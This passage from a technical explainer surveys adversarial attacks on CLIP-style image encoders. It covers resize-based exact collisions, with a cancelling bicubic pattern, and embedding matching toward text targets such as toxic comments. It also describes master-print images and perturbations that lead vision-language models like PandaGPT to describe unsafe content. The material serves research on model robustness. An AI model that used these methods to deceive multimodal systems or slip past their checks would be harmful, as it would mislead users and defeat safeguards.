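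The vision transformers in CLIP-style models typically replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Their attention layers use softmax, the same exponential formula that turns similarities into probabilities, and layer normalisation rescales each vector by its own spread. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that softmax makes the linear description approximate.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that softmax, layer normalisation and whole transformer blocks are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An encoder made of these parts is also real-analytic, so it can't be exactly linear on any small region unless it is linear everywhere. The paper's claim that language models are injective doesn't conflict with different images sharing an embedding, because a language model takes a sequence of discrete tokens as input,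 not continuous pixel values.

The blending experiment suggests that the encoder may still be close to linear over short distances. The measured rates of change also agreed with the singular values at the image that Salman and colleagues examined. But they report notable differences between the singular values of original and altered images, so the Jacobian changed even though the change to the image was too small to see.

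Many images can match the same embedding even when they form a curved surface instead of flat pieces, because a curved surface can have just as many dimensions. To move between matches on a curved surface, you have to keep changing direction, whereas on a flat piece you could follow one free direction to the edge. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through examples in which the inputs with the same output form curves instead of straight lines.

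### Exact collisions before the encoder

We can prove by counting that exact collisions exist without finding any. The collisions that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed in September 2026 arise when software shrinks an image before the encoder processes it.

Halving a picture's width turns every two columns of pixels into one. The simplest method, the box filter, averages each pair of neighbouring pixels. If both pixels are 100, raising one to 120 and lowering the other to 80 leaves the average at 100. Like the encoder, the resize has more inputs than outputs, so it has a null space. But the resizing software computes with whole numbers, so a suitable whole-number change leaves the output exactly the same, with no rounding error.

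Many image models use a more complicated filter called bicubic. When it halves the width, each new pixel is a weighted sum of eight old ones, with weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, all divided by 256. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that changing four neighbouring columns by +1, −3, +3 and −1 has no effect on the result if the pattern starts at the right column. Five new pixels depend on these columns, and the change to each of them is zero:

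| New pixel | Weights on the four columns (times 256) | Total change (times 256) |
|---|---|---|
| first | −9, −3, 0, 0 | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| second | 111, 29, −9, −3 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| third | 29, 111, 111, 29 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| fourth | −3, −9, 29, 111 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| fifth | 0, 0, −3, −9 | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Multiplying the pattern by 20 changes pixels by up to 60 brightness levels, which is easy to see, but the total is still zero. The researchers repeated it across selected rows to draw two horizontal bands in one picture and three in another, and asked how many bands each picture had. The two pictures are identical, bit for bit, after resizing.

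If two pictures $x_0$ and $x_1$ become identical after the resize $R$, then no encoder $f$ that receives the resized picture can tell them apart, however large or well trained it is, because $R(x_0)=R(x_1)$ implies $f(R(x_0))=f(R(x_1))$. A language model that reads the encoder's output can't tell them apart either, so its average accuracy over the two pictures can't be better than chance. This assumes that no other part of the system receives the original picture. A different resize or an enlarged crop can restore the difference.

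Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 image pairs for three vision-language systems, including LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder. The two images in every pair were identical after preprocessing. The researchers obtained the systems' output scores for 18 pairs, and the scores within each pair were exactly equal. None of the 147 control attempts produced an exact collision.

They also checked 20 bicubic configurations, each a model's resize at a stated input and output size. Every such filter has patterns of whole-number pixel changes that cancel, but a pattern is usable only if none of its changes is larger than 255, the most an 8-bit pixel can change.

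| Shrinking factor | Configurations | Largest entry in the pattern | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2 | at least 28 billion | no |
| 2.5 | 1 | at least 18,000 | no |

The construction is therefore possible for 17 configurations, including CLIP at 224 by 224 pixels, and impossible for three. Four of the 20 configurations use sizes that the model doesn't use by default. The division between whole and fractional factors is specific to bicubic resizing; with Lanczos, another common filter, the construction fails at a factor of 2 but works at 6 and 8. The three negative results rule out only patterns that cancel on every picture. Two particular pictures could still become identical when the software rounds its results.

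Such collisions are rare in ordinary photographs. None of the 200 benchmark images Cakiroglu and colleagues tried had an original size that gave a whole-number factor, so they first resized the images to 896 by 896 pixels. Very dark or bright pixels leave no room for the pattern. At a strength of 20, the construction worked on 48 of the 200 images, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight of those pairs. Saving a picture as a JPEG can also break the exact equality. Someone who chooses both the picture and its size can avoid these obstacles.

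## What changes when the target is a text, and how close must the match be?

Searching for an image that matches a text works as before, except that the target embedding $t$ comes from the text encoder. Unlike a photograph's embedding, a sentence's embedding may not match that of any image. In CLIP-style models, ordinary photographs have embeddings far from the sentence's, even when it describes them well.

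### The modality gap

Image embeddings lie in one narrow cone of the shared space and text embeddings in another. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) measured typical similarities for a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by comparing ten famous paintings with ten captions that name the title and the painter. The cosine similarity was between 0.27 and 0.33 for the right caption and between 0.03 and 0.20 for a wrong one. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the embeddings of a painting and its correct caption are still closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

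Researchers measure the gap in several ways. The most common is the distance between the average image embedding $\bar x$ and the average text embedding $\bar y$, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses. Another paper with the main title *Mind the Gap* (2025) averages the cosine over all combinations of an image and a text. For embeddings of length 1 this average equals $\bar x\cdot\bar y$, so the two measures are related:

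$$\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2=\|\bar x\|^2+\|\bar y\|^2-2\,\bar x\cdot\bar y$$

They can give different results, because $\|\bar x\|$ and $\|\bar y\|$ are larger when the cones are narrower. A third measure is how easily a classifier can tell from an embedding whether it came from an image or a text. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that two of the embedding's coordinates are often enough to do this perfectly. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that this also depends on the spread and shape of the two groups. The groups can therefore remain easy to tell apart even after their averages are moved together.

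### Why training leaves the gap in place

A simplified model shows how little the training loss gains from closing the gap. Suppose an image embedding is $(ra,\,h)$ and a text embedding is $(rb,\,-h)$, where the unit vectors $a$ and $b$ describe the content, the last coordinate only marks the type of input, and $r^2+h^2=1$. Their cosine is

$$r^2\,(a\cdot b)-h^2$$

With $h^2=0.35$, a caption with exactly the right content has a cosine similarity of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 with the image. A wrong caption with $a\cdot b=0.8$ has 0.17. The scaling factor of 100 turns this difference of 0.13 into 13, which makes the right caption $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, times as probable as the wrong one. The loss is then almost zero despite the gap between image and text embeddings. With a scaling factor of 1, the right caption would be only 1.14 times as probable, and training would still pull the pair together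 strongly.

Papers often use the inverse of this factor, the temperature $\tau$. When Mistretta and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the gap closed at $\tau=1$ but not at the usual $\tau=0.01$.

Researchers agree less about how the gap arises. Liang and colleagues argue that randomly initialised encoders start out in different cones, which contrastive training then keeps apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed the suspected causes other than the contrastive loss. The gap remained at the end of training, so the paper proposes the name "contrastive gap". *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes the gap to the training objective rather than initialisation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched training pairs, too little training, and biases in the information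 that training pairs contain. It notes that most of this work tested its hypotheses on small numbers of pairs. Several causes could operate together, since a loss that barely penalises the gap would preserve it whatever its origin.

Closing the gap can make a model worse. In the fine-tuning experiment, the average score for finding similar images on five datasets was 39.3 out of 100 at the low temperature and 27.0 at the high one. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that moving the two averages together steadily narrowed the gap on ten classification datasets but eventually reduced accuracy. Learned corrections narrowed the gap and kept or improved accuracy.

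### Where a text target leads the search

An embedding close to the text must be far from those of natural images, because angles between unit vectors obey the triangle inequality. Suppose every natural image has a cosine of at most 0.3 with the text, which means an angle of at least about 73 degrees. If a search finds an image with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees from the text, that image is at least about 47 degrees from every natural image, so its cosine with any of them is at most 0.69.

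Adversarial changes to an image's pixels can still bring its embedding close to that of a text. Zhang and colleagues reached an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between image and target text in ImageBind, changing pixels by at most eight brightness levels.

Moving an image's embedding close to the text target does no harm if the aim is to change a zero-shot label. It matters if the embedding will be the input to a head trained on image embeddings, or if the image should look like what the text describes.

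### Moving the text vector first

One remedy is to move the text embedding into the image region before the search and use the moved vector as the target. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, do this with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. For each prompt, they find the $k$ most similar captions in a dataset and place their embeddings in the columns of a matrix $E_T$, with the embeddings of the corresponding images in $E_I$. They then look for the matrix $R$ that solves

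$$\min_R\ \|RE_T-E_I\|_F\qquad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I$$

The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. The solution is $R=UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $E_IE_T^{\top}$. The target for the search is then $Rt$ instead of $t$.

In a two-dimensional example, two captions lie at 10 and 20 degrees, and their images lie at 80 and 94 degrees. The rotation that best maps the captions onto the images is 72 degrees, which puts the captions at 82 and 92. Each caption still misses its image by 2 degrees, because any rotation keeps the captions 10 degrees apart, while the images are 14 degrees apart. The same 72-degree rotation gives a prompt at 14 degrees a target at 86.

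Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found differences between image similarity and caption similarity throughout MS COCO. Using separate image and text models, they measured a cosine of 0.96 between two street scenes but only 0.44 between their captions. Two photographs of small birds had a cosine of −0.06, while their captions had 0.97. For CLIP's own encoders, the similarity of two images differed from that of their captions by about 0.15 (root mean square). No single rotation of the whole space can therefore line up texts and images exactly. Fitting a separate rotation to each prompt's neighbours requires the similarities to agree only among those neighbours.

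The evidence that the rotation improves a pixel search is weak. D'Orazio and colleagues report better pictures from their full method than from earlier searches that needed no training, but the method also has several other new components. In their tests of single components, only two variants differ in the rotation alone, and both lack a component that adds coarse structure before fine detail. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real photographs and is better when lower, was 185.1 with the rotation and 111.3 without it, so the rotation made the score worse here. The rotation also lowered the similarity to the original text from 0.46 to 0.31, as expected when the target moves away from the text.

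The benefit is clearer in retrieval. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) tested Procrustes alignment on collections that mix texts and images. Alignment alone beat the unprocessed embeddings on nearly all models. Alignment followed by subtracting an average embedding (centring) worked best.

### Optimisation-based visual inversion

Mistretta and colleagues introduced another way to turn a text embedding into an image embedding, called optimisation-based visual inversion. It feeds the vision transformer a few freely adjustable vectors in place of an image's patch vectors, repeating them to fill all the patch positions. Gradient descent then changes these vectors until the encoder's output is similar to the text embedding. The method uses no pixels, and there may be no image that produces those patch vectors.

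Using only a few adjustable vectors keeps the result in the image region. With many vectors, the loss approaches zero and the output moves to the text embedding itself. The researchers used one to four. They tested the method by searching for other captions of the same picture. Replacing the query's text embedding with the inverted one raised the average score from 37.7 to 40.6 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and from 40.8 to 44.4 for SigLIP.

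The result also depends on the number of steps. In the reverse procedure, which turns images into text embeddings, a run with four adjustable vectors gave the best retrieval after 17 steps. After 1,000 steps the result had moved back to the image region, and retrieval was about as good as with the original image embeddings. Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, criticise both procedures for the computation they require and for this dependence on the step count. They instead remove directions specific to images or to texts from the model's final projection matrices, which requires no search and gave better retrieval.

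In *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025) passed the inverted embeddings to the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. Such generators normally use a trained network, called a prior, to convert the text embedding into an image embedding. The scores below measure how well the pictures follow prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations.

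| Source of the generator's input | Cosine with the text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, 1 vector | 0.63 | 0.253 |
| Inversion, 3 vectors | 0.84 | 0.397 |
| Inversion, 6 vectors | 0.93 | 0.450 |
| Inversion, 9 vectors | 0.96 | 0.451 |
| 6 vectors, kept near the overall distribution of image embeddings | 0.80 | 0.389 |
| 6 vectors, kept near one real image's embedding | 0.88 | 0.415 |
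| Trained prior (ECLIPSE) | 0.65 | 0.410 |
| The text embedding itself | 1.00 | 0.457 |

The raw text embedding got the highest score, but the trained prior's pictures looked better. Inversion with one vector had almost the same cosine with the text as the trained prior but a much lower score. A realistic cosine with the text therefore doesn't guarantee a good image embedding; the direction in which the embedding differs from the text also matters. The two constrained versions improved the pictures by pulling the embedding towards those of real photographs. Without a constraint, the embedding's cosine with the nearest of 40,000 real images was only about 0.45. When the pull towards the overall distribution was too strong, every prompt produced a picture of a room.

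### How close is close enough for zero-shot classification?

A zero-shot classifier chooses the target text $t$ over a rival text $r$ if the image's embedding $z$ makes a smaller angle with $t$ than with $r$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the texts and $\varphi$ the angle between $z$ and $t$. By the triangle inequality, the angle between $z$ and $r$ is at least $\theta-\varphi$. If $\varphi<\theta/2$, this is more than $\theta/2$, so the target wins. With $c=\cos\theta$, the half-angle formula turns the condition into

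$$\cos\varphi>\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

| Cosine between the two texts | Match that guarantees the target wins |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | above 0.866 |
| 0.70 | above 0.922 |
| 0.80 | above 0.949 |
| 0.90 | above 0.975 |
| 0.99 | above 0.997 |

When there are many candidate texts, the one most similar to the target determines how close the match must be. An image whose cosine with the target is 0.92 will always be closer to the target than to any other text whose cosine with the target is below $2\times0.92^2-1\approx0.69$.

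The guarantee applies to the ranking, but the target's probability can still be modest. If the target and rival texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the image matches the target at 0.96, the image's similarity to the rival can be as high as 0.936. With a scaling factor of 100, the target is then about 11 times as probable as the rival.

The condition is sufficient, not necessary. A correct photograph has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its label and usually still gets that label. The threshold covers the worst case, in which the embedding misses the target exactly in the rival's direction. If $\psi$ is the angle between the direction of the miss and the direction from the target to the rival, the exact condition for $\varphi$ below 90 degrees is

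$$\tan\varphi\,\cos\psi<\tan(\theta/2)$$

For texts with cosine similarity 0.8, the right-hand side is 1/3. If the miss is nearly perpendicular to the rival's direction, with $\cos\psi=0.1$, any match above 0.29 is enough.

### The July 2024 results for text targets

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues used toxic comments of one, two and three tokens (the word pieces that a text encoder reads) as targets. They started from ImageNet photographs and searched for images whose ImageBind embeddings matched those of the comments. They counted a search as successful if ImageBind then classified the image as the intended text, which it did for every text in all three sets.

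| Comment length | Number of texts | Mean largest pixel change | In brightness levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 68 | 0.09 | 23 |
| 2 tokens | 332 | 0.07 | 18 |
| 3 tokens | 592 | 0.03 | 8 |

As with image targets, a correct label doesn't prove that the embeddings were equal, or even that they met the half-angle condition. The paper plots the cosines between matched images and their texts, and they don't overlap with the cosines between different texts. This shows that each image was closer to its text than the texts were to one another, which is a weaker condition than the half-angle rule. If two texts have a cosine of 0.8, an image with a cosine of 0.85 to its intended text could still be closer to the other text. The classifications are therefore the direct evidence that the images were closer to their intended texts than to the others.

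The paper doesn't state its pixel scale, but its image-quality figures fit a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, its peak signal-to-noise ratios of 43 to 47 decibels correspond to a typical pixel change of 0.0045 to 0.007, or one to two brightness levels. This conversion is likely but not certain, because the reported mean Euclidean lengths of the whole pixel change (0.98, 0.83 and 0.47 for the three sets) look too small on the same scale. For an image of this size, 43 to 47 decibels would imply lengths of roughly 1.7 to 2.7.

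Researchers who study adversarial images commonly allow changes of at most 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel, which is four or eight levels. If the conversion is right, the largest change per image averaged nearly three times the looser limit for one-token comments and about the same as that limit for three-token comments. The search had no such limit, so the results don't show whether it would have succeeded within one. Most pixels changed much less than the maximum, which explains how the images could still look unaltered.

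Searches with text targets needed more steps than those with image targets. They took about 40,000 steps instead of 25,000 at the lowest learning rate, and about 8,000 instead of 3,000 at the highest. Crossing the modality gap may be the reason, but the study didn't test this.

### One image that scores highly for many texts

In a text search over an image collection, an image ranks first if its cosine with the query is higher than every other image's, and real photographs score only about 0.3. An image can therefore rank first with a much looser match than the half-angle rule requires, and one image can do so for many queries.

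Freiberger and colleagues call such images CLIPMasterPrints. To find one, they maximise its lowest cosine with any text on a list of captions $C$, which means minimising

$$L(x)=-\min_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x),g(c)\big)$$

where $g(c)$ is the text embedding of caption $c$. At each step, the gradient improves the caption that currently fits worst. After 1,000 steps from random pixels, a single image had a cosine of 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten painting captions, well above every real painting. An image that started from an existing picture and could change by up to 15 levels per pixel reached 0.45 to 0.49. The researchers also used an evolutionary search that doesn't need the model's weights, and its image reached 0.32 to 0.38.

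The simplified model of the gap suggests why this is possible. An embedding $(0,-1)$ contains no content, only the coordinate that marks texts. Its cosine with every text is $h$, which is 0.59 for $h^2=0.35$, about twice the score of a correct photograph. Real master prints are more selective. The image from random pixels had a cosine of only 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image", while an actual noise image scored 0.28. But the effect extends beyond the chosen texts. A master print for 25 ImageNet labels also scored higher than, on average, 87% of the real images in the other 975 classes. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to labels with related meanings.

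To test whether the gap is responsible, they moved the image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the distance between their averages. This largely preserved accuracy. The table gives the percentage of real images in the 25 target classes that a master print outscores.

| Search method | Original model | Same image, shifted model | New image, made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
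| Gradient descent from random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Limited changes to a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The last column is a fairer test than the third because the search could adapt to the shift. The third column's images were optimised for the unshifted model, which makes the gap look like almost the whole explanation. In the last column, narrowing the gap made master prints considerably weaker, but the best one still beat most real images. The gap therefore explains only part of the problem, although the shift did not close it completely.

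The master print made from an existing picture still resembled it, but the cosine between the two embeddings was only 0.29, which also fits the idea that master prints leave the region of natural images. Searches limited to 10 or fewer levels per pixel gave poor results. Master prints also worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models with related training methods.

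## How does matching an embedding differ from attacking one classifier?

Attacks on image classifiers are older than CLIP. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely perceptible change can make a network misclassify an image. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. For a classifier made of an encoder $f$ and a head $h$, a search of this kind for a chosen wrong label $\ell$ minimises

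$$\mathrm{loss}\big(h(f(x_0+\delta)),\,\ell\big)+c\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the start image $x_0$, and the researcher varies $c$ to find the smallest change that produces the label. A matching search replaces the first term with $\tfrac12\|f(x_0+\delta)-t\|^2$, which contains the encoder $f$ and the target embedding $t$ but no head or label.

The two searches otherwise work the same way. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient of either loss term is $J^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss term with respect to the embedding. This vector is $f(x)-t$ when matching an embedding, and depends on the head's weights and the chosen label when attacking a classifier.

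### One boundary or one point

A classifier with $K$ labels outputs $\ell$ when the score of $\ell$ is higher than each of the other $K-1$ scores. The embeddings that satisfy these $K-1$ inequalities form a region, and the search can stop anywhere in it. An exact match in ImageBind has to satisfy 1,024 equations, one per coordinate, and only the target embedding satisfies them all.

A match therefore usually requires a larger pixel change. Take a yes/no head with the score $w\cdot z-b$, which outputs yes when the score is positive, and a start image whose score is $-m$. In the linear approximation, the shortest pixel change that reaches the boundary has length

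$$\frac{m}{\|J^{\top}w\|}$$

If changing an image to match the target embedding also moves it across the classifier's decision boundary, the smallest change that crosses the boundary can't be larger than the smallest change that matches the target, because the matching change also crosses the boundary.

### Fort's attack on the zero-shot classifier

In January 2021, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* applied the ordinary classifier attack to CLIP. Fort used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and frog. With the ten class names as candidate labels, CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly. Fort picked a wrong label $a$ for an image and changed the pixels to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability CLIP gives that label. This probability typically passed 90%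 in fewer than 100 steps.

This loss depends on the whole list of candidate labels. For a unit-length image embedding $\hat z$, text embeddings $t_j$ and scaling factor $s$, its gradient with respect to the embedding is

$$-s\sum_j p_j\,(t_a-t_j)$$

Gradient descent pushes the embedding towards the chosen text and away from each rival in proportion to that rival's current probability, so adding a label to the list changes the direction of the search. Once $p_a$ is close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, however far the embedding is from $t_a$. With a scaling factor of 100 and nine equally similar rivals, the chosen text reaches a probability of 90% when its cosine similarity is only 0.044 higher than theirs.

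The two losses have different minima, so running the attack for longer doesn't turn it into a match. Suppose there are only two labels, and their text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the image embedding points along $t_a-t_b$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with $t_a$. There, $a$ scores 63 higher than $b$. At $t_a$, where the matching loss is zero, $a$ scores only 20 higher.

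The model nevertheless misclassified Fort's images in the same way when he reworded the labels. An airplane altered to get the label "frog" also got the label "toad" from a list of alternative names. A classifier with longer descriptions labeled another airplane, altered to get the label "deer", as an "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was much weaker with these longer descriptions, and Fort gives examples, not success rates. He concludes that the altered image really looks like the new class to the model and that the attack doesn't merely exploit one label's wording.

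This probably works because the text embeddings of "hound" and "kitty" differ in much the same direction as those of "dog" and "cat", so an attack on one classifier can also affect related ones. We have no such reason to expect an effect on a classifier that answers a different question, such as whether the photograph was taken indoors.

### Two heads on the toy encoder

The three-pixel encoder turns an image into the embedding $(x_1,\,2x_2)$. The start image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the embedding (0.5, 1.0), and the target embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Two heads take the embedding as input. Head A outputs yes if the first coordinate is above 0.55, and head B outputs yes if the second is below 0.9. Both output no for the start image and yes for the target.

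| Search | Image | Embedding | Length of pixel change | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.50, 0.50, 0.5) | (0.50, 1.00) | 0 | no | no |
| attack on A | (0.56, 0.50, 0.5) | (0.56, 1.00) | 0.06 | yes | no |
| attack on B | (0.50, 0.44, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.88) | 0.06 | no | yes |
| attack on A and B | (0.56, 0.44, 0.5) | (0.56, 0.88) | 0.085 | yes | yes |
| match | (0.60, 0.40, 0.5) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.141 | yes | yes |

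Raising the first pixel by 0.06 flips head A's output but not head B's. Matching the target embedding flips both, but needs a change more than twice as large. Attacking both heads at once also needs a smaller change than matching does, but the attacker has to know both heads in advance. If someone later adds a head that outputs yes when the second coordinate is below 0.85, the match flips that head's output too, and the joint attack doesn't.

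Every head gives the match the same output as the target, so a head's output changes only if it differed between the start image and the target. For example, a head that outputs yes whenever the second coordinate is below 1.5 outputs yes for the start image, the target and the match.

An attack can also amount to matching an embedding if it must reproduce enough exact scores. In the toy example, suppose a head computes the sum and difference of the two coordinates, and the search must make them 1.4 and −0.2. Only the embedding (0.6, 0.8) gives those scores. For a linear head on a real encoder, the exact scores determine the embedding when the head has as many independent scores as the embedding has coordinates. Ordinary attacks need only the right order of scores, so a much wider range of embeddings will work.

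### Equal embeddings and nearly equal ones

If two images $x$ and $y$ have exactly the same embedding, every head gives them the same output. The proof takes one line. A head is a function of the embedding alone, and a function gives one result for one input, so

$$f(x)=f(y)\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(f(x))=h(f(y))$$

This holds for any $h$, including a head trained after the search ends. If the head uses random numbers, as image generators do, the two images give the same distribution of outputs. If it takes a second input, such as a question, that input must be the same for both images.

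Gradient descent normally ends with embeddings that are close but not equal. A head's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much its output can then differ. If $\|h(u)-h(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|$ for all embeddings $u$ and $v$, then

$$\|h(f(x))-h(t)\|\le L\,\|f(x)-t\|$$

For unit-length embeddings with cosine similarity $c$, the right-hand side is $L\sqrt{2-2c}$.

Zero-shot classification shows how demanding this can be. With a scaling factor of 100, the difference between two labels' scores changes by at most $100\,\|t_a-t_b\|$ per unit of embedding distance. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8, this constant is about 63. An image that matches another image's embedding at 0.99 is 0.141 away from it, so the score difference could shift by up to 8.9. In OpenAI's sample code, the label "a diagram" led "a dog" by only 5.5. If those two texts had a cosine of 0.8, it would take a match of about 0.996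 to guarantee that "a diagram" stayed ahead. (The half-angle rule gives the corresponding guarantee when the target is the label's own text embedding.)

A head that outputs only yes or no jumps at its boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Such a head gives the embedding the same output as the target if the embedding is closer to the target than the boundary is. In the toy example, A's boundary is 0.05 from the target and B's is 0.1. B flips after the first step of the matching search. After three steps, the embedding is (0.549, 0.802), which is 0.051 from the target, and A still outputs no. The fourth step reduces the distance to 0.041, and A flips too.

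Nearly all the remaining error at that point is in the first coordinate, which is less sensitive to pixel changes. In a real encoder, gradient descent is also likely to leave most of the error in the least sensitive directions. A head that relies on those directions could still distinguish a match from its target after other heads no longer can.

For an image generator or a language model, the Lipschitz constant may be so large that the bound is useless. Salman and colleagues estimated these constants for the encoder but not for any head, so how close a match must be for such heads has to be determined by experiment.

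### Tests on tasks that the search doesn't use

In *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues minimised one minus the cosine similarity between the altered input's embedding and the target embedding. They call the attack task-agnostic because this loss depends on the encoder and the target but uses no information about the downstream task. They then tested the altered inputs on zero-shot classifiers, a retrieval system, an image generator and a language model.

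Changing ImageNet photographs by at most one brightness level produced the target label in 93% of cases for ImageBind and 90% for AudioCLIP. With a limit of four levels or more, the rate was 100% for both. These rates were higher than the same classifiers' accuracy on the unaltered photographs, which was 67% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP.

The altered images were also closer to their target texts than genuine image-text pairs are to each other. The average cosine between a photograph and its correct label was 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. When each pixel could change by one level, the altered images averaged 0.57 and 0.36 with the false label. The paper claims this result for all its experiments with gradient access, but some averages at the smallest limits contradict it. Thermal images, for example, reached a cosine of 0.068 at the one-level limit, compared with 0.076 for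 genuine pairs. At limits of four levels and above, they too were closer than genuine pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 99% at standard limits, but only for zero-shot tasks. On ImageBind, sound clips got the target label in 100% of cases and retrieved the target caption in 99% once the limit was large enough. Thermal images reached 100% at a limit of eight levels, but the only labels were "person" and "street". Zero-shot classification is a lenient test of whether a match works on unknown tasks, because the text embedding the search targets is also one of the classifier's label vectors.

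Image generation is a harder test. The researchers passed ImageBind embeddings to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from them. A separate classifier then labelled the photographs and the generated pictures. The altered photographs differed from the originals by at most 16 levels.

| Input to the separate classifier | Gets the original label | Gets the target label |
|---|---|---|
| original photograph | 85% | 0% |
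| altered photograph | 77% | 0% |
| picture generated from the original's embedding | 42% | 0% |
| picture generated from the altered photograph's embedding | 0% | 64% |

The generator produced the target because its only input was the embedding. The separate classifier, which takes pixels as input and doesn't use ImageBind, never gave an altered photograph the target label. The 64% may also understate how well the attack works, since the generator often failed on unaltered photographs. The researchers write that they tested only source images from which the generator produces correctly classified pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the 42%.

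To test text generation, the researchers altered thermal images to match the embedding of the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a language model that reads ImageBind embeddings, what was in each image. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer described something unsafe. None of the answers for the original images did. For the altered images, the paper reports that 64% did in its text and 68% in its table.

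Another experiment shows that a successful attack on a classifier can be far from a match. Zhang and colleagues ran a randomised search that needs only the encoder's outputs, not its derivatives. Its loss used some wrong labels as well as the target. One version stopped as soon as the zero-shot label changed, and another continued to 100,000 queries. All the searches in this table were run on ImageBind with a limit of 16 levels.

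| Search | Average cosine with the target | Zero-shot success | Generated picture gets the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| random search, stopped early | 0.26 | 98% | 0% |
| random search, 100,000 queries | 0.37 | 98% | 38% |
| gradient search | 0.96 | 100% | 64% |

Stopping early left the cosine slightly below that of a genuine pair, which was enough to change the classifier's label but useless for the generator. With more queries, the attack's success rate stayed the same on the classifier but rose to 38% on the generator. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that other heads will behave as if they had received the target.

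### Language models that read patch vectors

LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images, reads the separate patch vectors from CLIP's image encoder, so matching the pooled embedding does not necessarily affect LLaVA. For example, if pooling simply averaged two patches, the values 0.2 and 0.8 would give the same result as 0.5 and 0.5.

An attacker can also target the patch vectors, but matching them is much harder than matching the pooled embedding. ViT-L/14 turns an image into 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the attacker has to match 262,144 numbers by adjusting only 150,528 pixel values. The counting argument that guarantees many matches for a pooled embedding no longer applies, and there may be no other image that matches all the patch vectors exactly.

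Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four newer vision-language models through their image encoders. They used 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and minimised the mean squared difference between the visual features of the altered image and the target. Each model's code exposes different features, so they adapted the search to each one. The search ran for 50 steps and never used the language model, which reduced the computation considerably because the encoders hold only 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters. Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and another language model judged whether the description fitted the target.

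They also ran an untargeted version that maximised the distance from the original features. It had to start from a very slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the difference $f(x)-f(x_0)$ is zero and so is the gradient. They counted this version as successful if the description no longer fitted the original image.

| Model | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.20 | Untargeted, limit 0.05 |
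|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM 7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The limits are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so they correspond to about 13 and 51 brightness levels. The large gap between targeted and untargeted success is consistent with it being easier to leave a region than to reach a particular point. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since almost any wrong description counts as an untargeted success.

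Zini and colleagues suggest that Phi-3.5-Vision is more robust than the others, but the success rates alone don't establish this. The search may have failed to bring the features close to the target in only 50 steps, or the language model may have tolerated the remaining differences. Separating these explanations would require comparing the final feature distances across the models.

### Is the method "fundamentally different"?

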